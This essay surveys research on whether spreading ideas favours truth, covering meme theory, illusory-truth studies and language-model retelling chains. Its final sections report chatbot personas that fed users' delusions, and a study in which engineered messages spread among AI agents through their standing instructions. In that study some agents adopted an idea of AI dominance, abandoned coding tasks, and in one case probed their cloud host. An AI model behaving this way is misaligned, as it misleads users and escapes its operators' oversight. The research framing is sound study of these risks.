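# Telling true ideas from catchy ones when AI systems spread them

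## What makes an idea spread and what makes it true

Ideas spread when someone hears a claim or an argument, remembers part of it, and tells someone else. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how far this process favors true ideas. The question is more pressing now that language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) write, summarize and repeat arguments in enormous numbers. Developers also train these models partly on ratings of their answers by people or other models. At each of these steps, some arguments survive and others drop out. If correct arguments survive more often, people who rely on these models will tend to learn from them, but if arguments survive only because readers like or remember them, people may grow more confident without becoming better informed.

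Events eventually expose many false claims, as when a forecast fails or a bridge falls down. Philosophical and moral claims seldom face such a test. A conceptual question, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people, is one where argument can make progress even though there is no accessible right answer to check against. Sorting good answers to such questions from bad ones requires an evaluation signal, which is anything measurable that stands in for quality, such as a reader's rating, a debate verdict or a check of a proof.

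### Soundness, persuasiveness and tracking the truth

A sound argument is one whose conclusion follows from its premises and whose premises are true. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience's beliefs, whether or not it is sound. A correct proof that nobody can follow is sound but persuades no one. The argument behind the American fear of booby-trapped Halloween candy, an example in *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001), was persuasive but unsound. In 1975 *Newsweek* reported that several children had died and hundreds had narrowly escaped injury from blades and needles in their treats. By 1985, 60% of parents in an ABC News poll worried about it. The sociologist Joel Best then reviewed every reported incident since 1958 and found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. The conclusion that parents should check the candy follows reasonably from the premise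 that strangers are tampering with it, but that premise was false.

The Halloween story was also contagious. An idea's contagiousness is the average number of new people or systems that each holder passes it to. The idea keeps spreading if that number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Contagiousness differs from persuasiveness, since people repeat stories they doubt and keep quiet about dull facts they firmly believe.

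A process tracks the truth if, other things equal, a claim's being true makes the process more likely to keep it. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for individual beliefs, which asks whether the person would still believe the claim if it were false. A clock that stopped at noon would show noon at any hour, so someone who reads it at noon has a true belief but not knowledge. Nozick also required that the person would still believe the claim in slightly different circumstances where it was still true. The worried parents of 1985 fail the main test because they believed in the poisoner when there was hardly any poisoning to report.

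The test doesn't work for truths that could not have been false. Seven has to be prime, for example, so "if it were false" describes no possible situation. Many philosophers think basic moral principles are necessary truths too. Nozick dropped the main condition for such truths and kept the companion condition. A more practical substitute is to compare claims instead of situations, by giving the process a mixture of equally appealing true and false claims and checking whether it keeps more of the true ones. This works only if somebody already knows which claims are true, and that is hard to establish for conceptual questions.

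### Selection and attraction

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for whatever people copy from one another, such as tunes, catchphrases and ways of building an arch. *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) explains that Dawkins was more interested in a general rule than in an analogy with genes. The rule is that evolution happens wherever copies vary and some variants leave more copies than others. This uneven copying is selection, and the variants that win need not be true or good for the people who copy them. One of Blackmore's examples is a study by Hofhuis and Boudry of the witch trials in the German city of Trier. They looked for someone who profited from the trials and found no one. The beliefs behind the trials spread even though the trials were slow, expensive and ruinous for whole communities.

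*Memes*, an essay from a London School of Economics project on how facts travel, objects to this neutrality. It argues that if a meme's success is measured only by how well it spreads, the theory gives no basis for calling one idea right and another mistaken, yet Dawkins clearly wants to make such judgments about evolution and religion. The objection is fair up to a point. A theory of how ideas spread cannot also serve as a theory of truth, which is a good reason to measure spread and truth separately.

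The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that ideas spread by copying. People usually rebuild what they heard from the parts they remember and from what makes sense to them, rather than reproducing it, and different people's versions tend to change in the same direction. This is called attraction, and the common form the versions drift toward is an attractor. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) treat "factors of attraction" as another name for content biases, which are tendencies to remember or pass on some kinds of content, such as threats or disgust, more than others.

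Heath and colleagues recount how groups with opposite loyalties spread rumors with nearly the same plot during the Detroit race riots of 1943. White residents told of an attack on a woman at a bridge, and the story grew with each telling until the attacker had killed her and thrown her baby into the river. Black residents told of white sailors throwing a black baby from the bridge.

Attraction can change what a population believes even when nobody prefers one version to another. Suppose a medical claim circulates with a caveat ("in some patients"), and everyone who hears it retells it exactly once. Retellers drop the caveat 20% of the time and restore a missing one 5% of the time. The share of copies without the caveat eventually settles at four in five, whatever it was at the start, because at that point the caveat is dropped as often as it is restored (20% of one fifth equals 5% of four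 fifths). If every copy has the caveat to begin with, about three quarters lack it after ten retellings. Persuading people to choose better claims to share would not help in this example, because everyone retells whatever they hear.

### Remembering, believing and passing on

People may remember an idea, believe it or pass it on, and experiments suggest that success at one of these doesn't reliably predict success at the others. Transmission chains, in which each participant retells what the previous one said, usually test memory (researchers now run them with language models too). Stubbersfield had 120 people read and recall urban legends in chains of three. They recalled the highly emotional legends more accurately, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. But what people remember can differ from what they share. According to Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral*, people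 are willing to pass on both stories about survival and stories about social life, but they remember the social ones longer.

The gap between what people believe and what they pass on is wider. Heath and colleagues studied it with urban legends because people tell them as true. In their first study, 63 students rated 112 legends for the emotions they aroused, their plausibility and their storytelling, and said how willing they would be to pass each one along. When a legend was one standard deviation more plausible, willingness to pass it along was about a third of a standard deviation higher. With plausibility and the other ratings held fixed, more disgusting legends also scored higher on willingness, by 0.27 standard deviations. A moral or practical advice made no detectable difference.

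Disgusting stories could differ from others in ways the ratings missed, so for the second study the researchers rewrote them. They drew twelve legends at random from their disgusting ones and made mild, medium and strong versions. In one, a man spots a dead rat in his soda bottle before he drinks; in the medium version he has already drunk half, and in the strong one he swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read all twelve stories at a single strength. Their average ratings, on seven-point scales, were:

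| Version | Would pass it on | It happened | It could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Strong | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

Students were most willing to pass on the versions they found least credible. With everything else held fixed, the same students still favored plausible stories, but disgust increased their willingness to share a story more than plausibility did.

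Those are answers on a questionnaire. The third study looked at what people actually repeat by counting how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 disgusting legends. Each additional disgusting motif, such as eating something foul or touching vermin, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. Plausibility had no significant effect. But all the predictors together accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and the people who run such sites enjoy debunking, which may lead them to choose more outlandish stories. The studies also measured whether readers thought the stories were true but did not check whether they were.

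Wording alone can make a claim seem truer. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) replaced a word in each of 30 obscure rhyming sayings with a synonym that broke the rhyme, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students rated how accurately each saying described human behavior, on a nine-point scale. The rhyming originals averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions equally easy to understand, and all of them denied thinking that rhyming sayings are more accurate. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), by the same researchers, found that the advantage shrank when participants were cautioned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

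They argue that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process and that readers mistake this ease, called fluency, for truth. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Blohm (2023), in *Rhyme as reason*, tracked readers' eye movements and again found that rhyming couplets seemed more meaningful. The study found no general gain in reading ease, although reading times on the rhyme words explained part of the effect. Some of the altered sayings in the 1999 study are also clumsy ("Great spenders are bad loaners"), so the effect may be due to good phrasing in general rather than rhyme.

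Repetition has by far the largest literature. In the standard experiment, people see a set of statements and later rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The gain was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but this difference was not significant after accounting for how the studies differed. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

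Trusting familiar statements can be reasonable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* argues that people who choose decent friends and newspapers will meet true statements more often than false ones, so familiarity is some evidence of truth until an advertiser starts repeating something misleading. The habit is only as reliable as whatever determines which statements get repeated. It also extends beyond trivia. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists opinions and moral judgments among the materials on which researchers have found it.

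Ye and colleagues found that the illusory truth effect was 0.10 when participants judged each statement's truth on first seeing it, compared with 0.47 when they read passively. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but cues that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

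The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that results like these make people look much more gullible than they are. His argument starts from evolution. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People still listen, so they must have some way of filtering what they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance*, which Mercier wrote with Sperber, Clément and others, is the original statement of this idea. *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) argues that people filter mainly by comparing a message with what they already believe. They reject a message that clashes with those beliefs unless its source has earned their trust or it comes with good arguments. Mercier infers that propaganda and advertising mostly fail. He thinks that when false beliefs do catch on, people hold most of them "reflectively", which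 means that they profess them without acting on them much.

There is good evidence that people can tell true claims from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect of repetition. They were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of repetition and truth in one experiment. Its 160 participants saw 30 health claims, then rated those and 30 new ones from 1 to 100. Seeing a claim earlier raised its perceived truth by about 4 points, whereas true claims were rated 34 points higher than false ones. For willingness to share,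 the difference was 2 points for repetition and 26 for truth.

So Mercier is largely right about people's ability to judge ordinary factual claims. How often they use that ability is less clear, because these experiments told people to judge accuracy, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction improves their judgment. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of a book by Mercier accepts that people are discerning but doesn't accept that successful deception is therefore rare. The claim about reflective beliefs has at least anecdotal counterexamples. Heath and colleagues think the candy legends damaged trick-or-treating, and that a rumor about gangs murdering drivers who flashed their headlights discouraged many people from this useful courtesy.

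A bigger worry is that checking a message against existing beliefs may not work for conceptual questions. It works for everyday health and news because those beliefs are mostly right, but on conceptual questions they are often in dispute. Checking against them would favor whatever agrees with current opinion, and people would doubt a sound but unfamiliar argument, as Pfänder and Altay found they do with true news.

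### What a small bias does over many rounds

Vigilance and catchiness have opposing effects on the spread of false claims, and when copying repeats, a slight imbalance between them is enough to determine which claims dominate. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of true and false claims, and people copy the false ones 10% more often in each round. After ten rounds, there are about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) false claims for every true one, and true claims make up 28% of the total. After fifty rounds, they make up less than 1%.

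If a check now removes 10% of the false claims in every round, each round multiplies the ratio of false to true claims by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After ten rounds, true claims make up about 52.5% of the total, so the check does little more than cancel the bias. If it caught less than 9.1% of false claims per round, the share of true claims would fall. If the check also removes 5% of the true claims each round, their share after ten rounds is about 40%. Real copying rates vary, but a lasting difference between them compounds in the same way.

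### Why the top scorer misleads

Instead of leaving arguments to spread, one can score them and keep the best. Treat soundness for the moment as a matter of degree, and suppose that an argument's score is its soundness plus its appeal, where the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution around zero. Then the expected soundness of an argument with a given score is

expected soundness = score × var(soundness) / (var(soundness) + var(appeal))

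where "var" is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity differs from one argument to the next. A high score has to come from somewhere, and the quantity that varies more is the likelier source. With equal variances, an argument that scores 4 has an expected soundness of 2. If appeal varies three times as much, the expected soundness is 1 and appeal supplies the other 3.

Choosing by score still beats choosing at random. Suppose soundness has a variance of 1 and we pick the best of a thousand arguments. Someone who could see soundness directly would pick an argument with a soundness of about 3.2. Picking by score gives a soundness of 2.3 when appeal and soundness have equal variances, and 1.6 when appeal has three times the variance. In that last case, the winner has the highest score of the three, about 6.5, even though it is the least sound.

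All of this assumes that appeal and soundness are unrelated, but in the disgust experiment, the changes that made people more willing to pass stories on also made the stories less believable. If the variance of appeal is three times that of soundness and the correlation between them is below about −0.58, the highest-scoring arguments are on average less sound than an argument drawn at random.

Many evaluation signals give only a pass or a fail, and a high pass rate for sound arguments can be misleading if unsound arguments pass almost as often. Suppose 80% of sound arguments pass a test, but so do 70% of unsound ones. For an argument with even odds of being sound, a pass raises the probability that it is sound to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and a fail lowers it to 40%. If only one argument in ten was sound to begin with, a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. The strength of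 the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. If only 20% of unsound arguments passed, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

Weak tests can add up to stronger evidence if they err independently. Passing ten tests like the first one would then raise a probability of 50% to 79%. Ten readers who are all misled by the same turn of phrase do not err independently, and neither do ten copies of one model judge, a language model that grades the output of people or other models. If they always err together, the nine extra passes add no evidence and the probability stays at 53%.

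## Language models retelling stories in chains

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain in *Remembering* (1932), a laboratory version of the game of telephone in which each participant sees only the previous one's retelling. The researcher lists the pieces of information in the original text and counts how many remain at each step. Running several chains from the same text helps separate consistent changes from accidental ones. When the participants are language models, each step usually goes to a fresh copy of the model, given an instruction and the latest version of the text.

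Retelling chains make it easy to find where a text changed, because the researcher has the original and every later version. If chains that start from very different texts end up alike, the cause must be the retellers or their instructions. But a chain measures how closely the retellings match the first text, not whether they are true. If the first text makes a false claim, perfect retellers will pass it on. Few studies put both true and false claims into the chain to see which last longer.

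### Human biases in an early chatbot

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five earlier experiments on people and gave them to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompt asked for a shorter version and allowed the model to omit information. Each summary went back in with the same prompt until the story had been through three rounds, and the researchers ran five such chains per experiment. In every experiment the model favored the same kinds of content as people had:

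| Material | Kept more often | Than | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wife cooks for her husband's boss | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 |
| A girl flies to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| A student's day | Social information, such as an affair with a professor | Nonsocial information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Reports on products such as running shoes | Threats, such as sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
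| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive content | Other content | 8 |

The flight story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to steal it or to help her. The model's retellings mostly used the unpleasant interpretation, as people's do.

ChatGPT did not match people exactly. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. In the early steps of their chains, people had also favored details that broke the stereotype, which ChatGPT never did.

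Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training data. People wrote most of it, and what they wrote down and preserved reflects what they like to remember and repeat. The experiments can't rule out that some of the favored details were simply the sensible ones to keep. The product reports were meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a warning about sprained ankles is probably more useful to him than a remark about smelly fabric. The experiments also didn't test whether the models favor true information, since the materials were invented. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single retelling was enough to produce the biases.

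### Where long chains end up

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains, of 50 retellings each. They used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and four open models from Meta and Mistral. Each chain repeated one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. For each combination of model and instruction, the researchers started five chains from each of 20 human-written texts, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

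One of the starting texts was an angry message that begins "You are certainly no friend of mine." Its writer complains of a false accusation, quotes two sneers about his service in Vietnam and calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard." After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the message had become a calm explanation of why "I need to end our friendship." The quotations and insults were gone, and so was the original point that the two were not friends. A chain with instructions to take inspiration from the message ended in a short essay on empathy and authentic relationships, and one with instructions to continue it ended in a eulogy for a "dear friend."

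To estimate where chains were heading, the researchers plotted each property's value in the final text against its value in the starting text, with one point per chain, and fitted a straight line:

final value = a + s × starting value

If the slope *s* is zero, the starting text makes no difference to the predicted ending. If it is close to one, differences between the starting texts persist. The strength of the attractor is therefore 1 − *s*. Its position is *a* / (1 − *s*), the value that the line leaves unchanged.

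Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, *a* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. The attractor then has a position of 0.5 and a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should reach 0.1 after 50 retellings, 0.34 after another 50 and about 0.44 after 50 more. Each block of 50 retellings removes 60% of the remaining distance to the attractor.

By this definition, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. This result is limited because a single line gives only one position, even when the texts split into two groups. In the two Llama models, positivity ended up with two separate peaks, so the estimated position may fall between them, where few texts finish.

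The comparison of instructions is more informative. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The 95% credible interval for the difference in strength was 0.22 to 0.42. These tasks differ in more than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also ran chains that varied only how much change was allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, at values close to zero.

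A model's first answer can be a poor guide to where its chain will end. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one retelling but much more toxic after nine. Small biases can have large effects because changes in one direction add up faster than random ones. Suppose each retelling makes a text one point more cheerful on a 100-point scale, while random variation moves it up or down by about five points. The bias would be hard to notice in a single answer, but random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of retellings. After 25 retellings, the bias has added 25 points and the random changes typically total about 25 as well. After 50, the totals are 50 and about 35. In a real chain, the bias would weaken as the text neared the attractor.

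Slow accumulation of this kind is more typical of open-ended tasks. Perez and colleagues compared the texts at each step with those from the first retelling, and found that the differences grew in most conditions, but less often when models were told to rephrase.

In a companion project, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), ten agents were connected in a network. Each wrote a new story based on its neighbors' stories, and repeated this for ten generations. The stories grew more alike, and this happened fastest when every agent could read every other agent's work. In a single chain of 50 agents, the story changed in bursts, with long stretches in which it barely changed. These results are preliminary, with only five runs for each network.

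### What happens to the facts

None of the four properties in the telephone game measures accuracy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured it by having models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news sentence, a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the sentence into Thai and back, by the tenth round trip a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion, and by the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car.

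The researchers split each version into separate claims and had a model check them against the original, which the researchers assumed to be true. In chains that passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Stricter prompts reduced the loss of accuracy, and so did making the model's choice of words less random. At the least random setting, accuracy in chains through French slipped for two rounds and then held steady. All of these models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

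In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, in chains of 100 steps. They told each agent to share "the important parts" of a message with the next. A 195-word news article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words, and on average 8.8 of its 26 tracked details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges and quotations were gone within three steps.

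They also wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners that gave the same facts with different degrees of confidence. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from the final wording about how sure the original writer had sounded.

Models and people can preserve different things when they retell a story. Disgust makes people more willing to pass on an urban legend, but it almost vanished from these chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about a change of job, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of the versions of the anxious post and 94% of those of the angry post still conveyed mainly the original emotion, compared with 4% for the disgusted post. Most versions of the disgusted post had become hopeful. When the model then rewrote the final versions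 for a human reader, the figure for anxiety fell to 27%. In separate experiments, people recalled fewer facts from texts that had been through the chains than from the originals, but rated those texts as more credible and polished.

Some of this loss probably comes from asking models for only the important parts. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told models to pass on everything in a work briefing of twelve facts. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97% of the facts on average after six steps, whatever format the messages used. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model, kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format.

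Zeng also directly compared how well a truth and a falsehood survived. Partway through the small model's chains, he replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a false one, then continued both the altered and the unaltered versions. Three steps later, the false name remained in 83–100% of the altered chains, depending on the format, and the true name remained in 86–100% of the unaltered ones. The chains were fairly faithful, but being true gave a name almost no advantage, though nothing else in the briefing could have revealed the mistake.

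The result changes when agents can check what they are told. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had chains of eight agents play small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Because the rules were known to the researcher, a reader model could mark each one as right, wrong or missing in every note:

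| What happened in the next note | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A correct rule stayed correct | 89% | 87% |
| A wrong rule stayed wrong | 60% | 49% |
| A wrong rule became correct | 16% | 20% |
| A missing rule appeared correctly or otherwise | 14% | 15% |

Correct rules lasted longer than wrong ones, so these chains tracked the truth to some extent. The most likely reason is that each agent could test the inherited rules in its own game, although the rules that agents got wrong may also have been harder to state. Errors were rare, at 4–6% of the rules in late notes. Omissions were the larger problem, since even late notes stated only about half of the rules correctly.

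Much of that loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Liu compared the chains with a single agent that played all eight games and remembered everything. In the ten games where the chains fell furthest behind this agent, letting each writer consult the full record of earlier games closed 70% of the score gap for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, though the notes were no longer than before. Telling the writers to write better notes made little difference.

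Agents passing on a philosophical argument would have no game to test its premises in. They could reread the original text and check its reasoning, but a false premise might survive as easily as the false name did.

### Distortion and competition

In these chains, each version goes to exactly one reader, who has to retell it, so a catchy version reaches no more readers than a dull one. The angry message became a eulogy through attraction, as retellers rewrote it, rather than through selection, since no one chose between the two.

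Details within a text do compete for space when the model has to shorten it. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how much this matters with four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods and four about a university hosting a controversial speaker. Half of the arguments were "strong", a label based on earlier research into what people find persuasive. Each argument went down 100 chains alone and another 100 in a text with its three rivals. The researchers then counted how many of its eight key concepts were left. Four of the arguments show the pattern most clearly:

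| Argument | Strength | Concepts left when alone | Concepts left with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser housing reduces emissions | Weak | 34% | 14% |
| The speaker would harm the university's reputation | Weak | 38% | 15% |
| Universities should protect free speech | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| The event could turn violent | Strong | 28% | 29% |

Across all eight arguments, the strong ones kept 25% of their concepts in the shared texts and the weak ones 14%. When each argument was retold alone, strength made little difference. Sharing a text with rivals lowered retention by an average of 15 percentage points for the weak arguments and 3 for the strong ones, but with only eight arguments that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

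Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as a "quality filter", but they counted an argument as strong if it came readily to mind and people found it relevant and persuasive. They did not check whether it was sound. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions may well be true, even if people seldom think of it. The experiment is better evidence that models under pressure to shorten a text keep its more persuasive arguments. However, the model was only choosing what to keep within one message. Whole messages can compete only if agents can ignore some of them and send others to many readers.

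## Self-spreading ideas among chatbots and AI agents

In the spring of 2025, Reddit users began posting long, mystical texts that their chatbots had written about themselves. Some were prompts for other people to paste into their own chatbots, which might then take on a similar character and write more such texts. Readers could ignore a text or copy it as often as they liked, so some texts could reach far more people than others.

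### The chatbot personas of 2025

The fullest account of these cases is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Typically, a user of GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, reported that the chatbot had "awakened". The user wrote a short introduction on Reddit and posted below it a long statement in which the chatbot described its own consciousness. Over the next few weeks, the account posted less about the user's earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote more of the posts. Many users and their chatbots then took up a project, such as campaigning for AI rights, founding an online community or writing manifestos that they hoped would enter the training data of future models. Lopez calls the characters these chatbots adopted "Spiral Personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals as a symbol of consciousness, growth and unity among AI systems.

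Users relied on two kinds of text to carry the personas into new conversations. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chatbot. "Spores" are files that describe one particular persona so that its user can recreate it later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half produced such a persona. She didn't compare them with anything else, such as other mystical prompts, so the test can't show how much the seeds' wording mattered.

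Lopez found almost no cases of the full pattern before January 2025 and a surge at the beginning of April. She suspects that a March 27 update to GPT-4o caused the surge, since the version notorious for flattering its users came out a month later, after the surge had begun. Activity declined in August after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company restored the model within days when users protested.

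Lopez found these cases by looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of public accounts by hand. Many accounts went through the same unusual sequence of events, which is good evidence that the pattern existed. But her search cannot show what share of users were affected. It missed people who kept their conversations private, and the most dramatic accounts were probably the easiest to find. She names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Without a comparison group, she cannot tell whether these were more common among the affected users than among other people who post about AI.

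### Parasites, good deeds and fiction

Lopez thinks most of the personas behaved like parasites. They encouraged their users' false beliefs, including an inflated sense of their own importance, and the users went on to create more personas. She doesn't think this requires a plan, since parasites in nature don't need one. She also takes seriously the possibility that the personas are a kind of person with real interests, or that some are deliberately preparing for an AI takeover.

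A commenter on Lopez's essay, nostalgebraist, objected that the users' behavior makes sense without any parasite. People who believe that a chatbot is a sentient being in trouble have an obvious reason to spread its messages, since they want to help. If they are wrong, this is misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared the essay to a description of Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes people gather in large buildings to read it aloud, without mentioning that they believe it. Lopez replied that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant with a fungal infection might feel happy and eager to share the feeling.

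Both readings can be right, because one concerns the users' reasons and the other concerns what happened to the users. Nostalgebraist's more important point is that a theory can't predict which texts readers will copy if it leaves out what they believe and care about.

Another commenter observed that the most contagious texts would claim to come from a sentient being whether or not the models were sentient. The popularity of these texts is therefore no evidence for or against the models' sentience.

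Another explanation is that the chatbot is playing a stock character from fiction, and the user either plays along or mistakes the performance for a confession. Several commenters traced the personas' imagery to fiction in the training data, such as the SCP Foundation, a collaborative website of horror stories. But one of them cautioned that a model with something new to describe would also have to borrow its imagery from existing texts, so finding the source of the imagery doesn't settle whether the description is accurate.

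It is also unclear how much information the texts carried from one conversation to the next. Some users were upset that strangers seemed to have stolen insights they had reached with their own chatbots. Lopez takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently. If so, the personas are more like the attractors in retelling chains than copies of one original. A commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make neighboring proteins misfold in the same way. A prion passes on very little information because its neighbors could already take that shape, and a seed might similarly trigger behavior the model was already prone to.

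A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, tries to draw testable predictions from the biological analogy. It argues that a pattern of text and behavior is what reproduces and the persona is only a symptom, so even a friendly, sincere persona could belong to a pattern that harms users. It predicts that patterns depending on long private relationships will become fairly mild, because a user who breaks down stops coming back. Patterns that only need someone to post a manifesto once can do more damage and still spread. If selection is strong, distinct varieties should have appeared by late 2026, and decorative features such as spirals should have changed more than features that help a persona survive.

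One commenter on the essay thinks selection among texts had little to do with it. In this commenter's view, training had rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk that kept some users engaged, and new cases largely ended when the model was no longer available. The timing roughly fits that explanation, but the explanation is incomplete, because users also brought up the same personas on other companies' models.

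### Ideas engineered to spread

Reddit posts can't show what would have happened if a text had been different or had reached a different model. To test this, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, created self-spreading ideas and released them among agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. An idea counts as a "mind virus" if the agents that adopt it then spread it to others. Some of the ideas were ideologies, which the researchers classed as benign (concern for whales or for the welfare of AI systems) or harmful (the dominance of one country or of AI over people). Others were instructions to do something on the agent's computer, from saving an advertisement to deleting files.

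In the team setting, six agents shared a coding project. One of them started with the idea in its standing instructions and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the other agents learned that the system was about to erase their working memory, and they had one last chance to save notes. A model judge scored the notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as converted only if its notes scored 3, which required clearly advocating the idea.

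In the chain setting, agents met in pairs for ten turns each. The system then erased the conversation, leaving only the agents' files, and each converted agent met new partners. The idea could therefore spread further only through what the agent had written down.

The researchers had a model write and revise the messages, and kept the versions that scored best. In the team setting, a version's score was the average of the judge's ratings over four runs. In the chain setting, a version scored higher if an agent tried to pass the idea on and if the next agent showed signs of having taken it up with its content intact. No score depended on whether a message was true or well argued, and the study did not compare true ideas with false ones.

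Contagiousness in the chain setting is the chance of converting a partner multiplied by the number of partners. For messages that called for actions, the chance of converting a partner depended on where an agent stored the text. Agents that put it in their standing instructions, which they read every time they started up, converted 55% of their partners. At that rate, the message spreads if each agent meets two new ones (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). Agents that put it in another file converted only 17%, so each would have to meet six for the message to spread. Most of these failures happened because the agent never properly tried to pass the message on.

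In the team setting, the idea that AI should dominate people spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread more widely. In one run, Haiku agents left their coding tasks to work on software for translating whale calls. Harmful ideas could also change what agents did, though only one of 20 trials involved an agent probing the cloud service that hosted it.

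More capable models were often, but not always, more resistant. In the chain setting, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a message directly into its instructions, it deleted the text and warned its partner.

The advantage of benign ideas over harmful ones is not evidence that models favor true ideas, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a harmless idea can still be false.

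### Spreading while the content dissolved

In the ideological chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an idea's spread separately from its content. For spread, a judge checked whether an agent's files contained material likely to make it pass something on. For content, the researchers asked the agent questions designed to draw out the original ideology and scored the answers from 0 to 2. An agent could stay in the chain even if it no longer held the ideology.

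Some ideas scored lower on content from one meeting to the next but kept converting new agents at about the same rate, even after the original ideology was lost. In one chain, a case for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real and asking it to do the same. In another, an argument for American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on.

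Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. The new agents already had default instructions to be helpful and resourceful, and these mixed with the message. Agents also reworded the message, usually making it more acceptable to themselves. This is the same kind of attraction that turned an angry message into a eulogy in the retelling chains. But here selection also affected which versions survived, because any version that no agent passed on disappeared.

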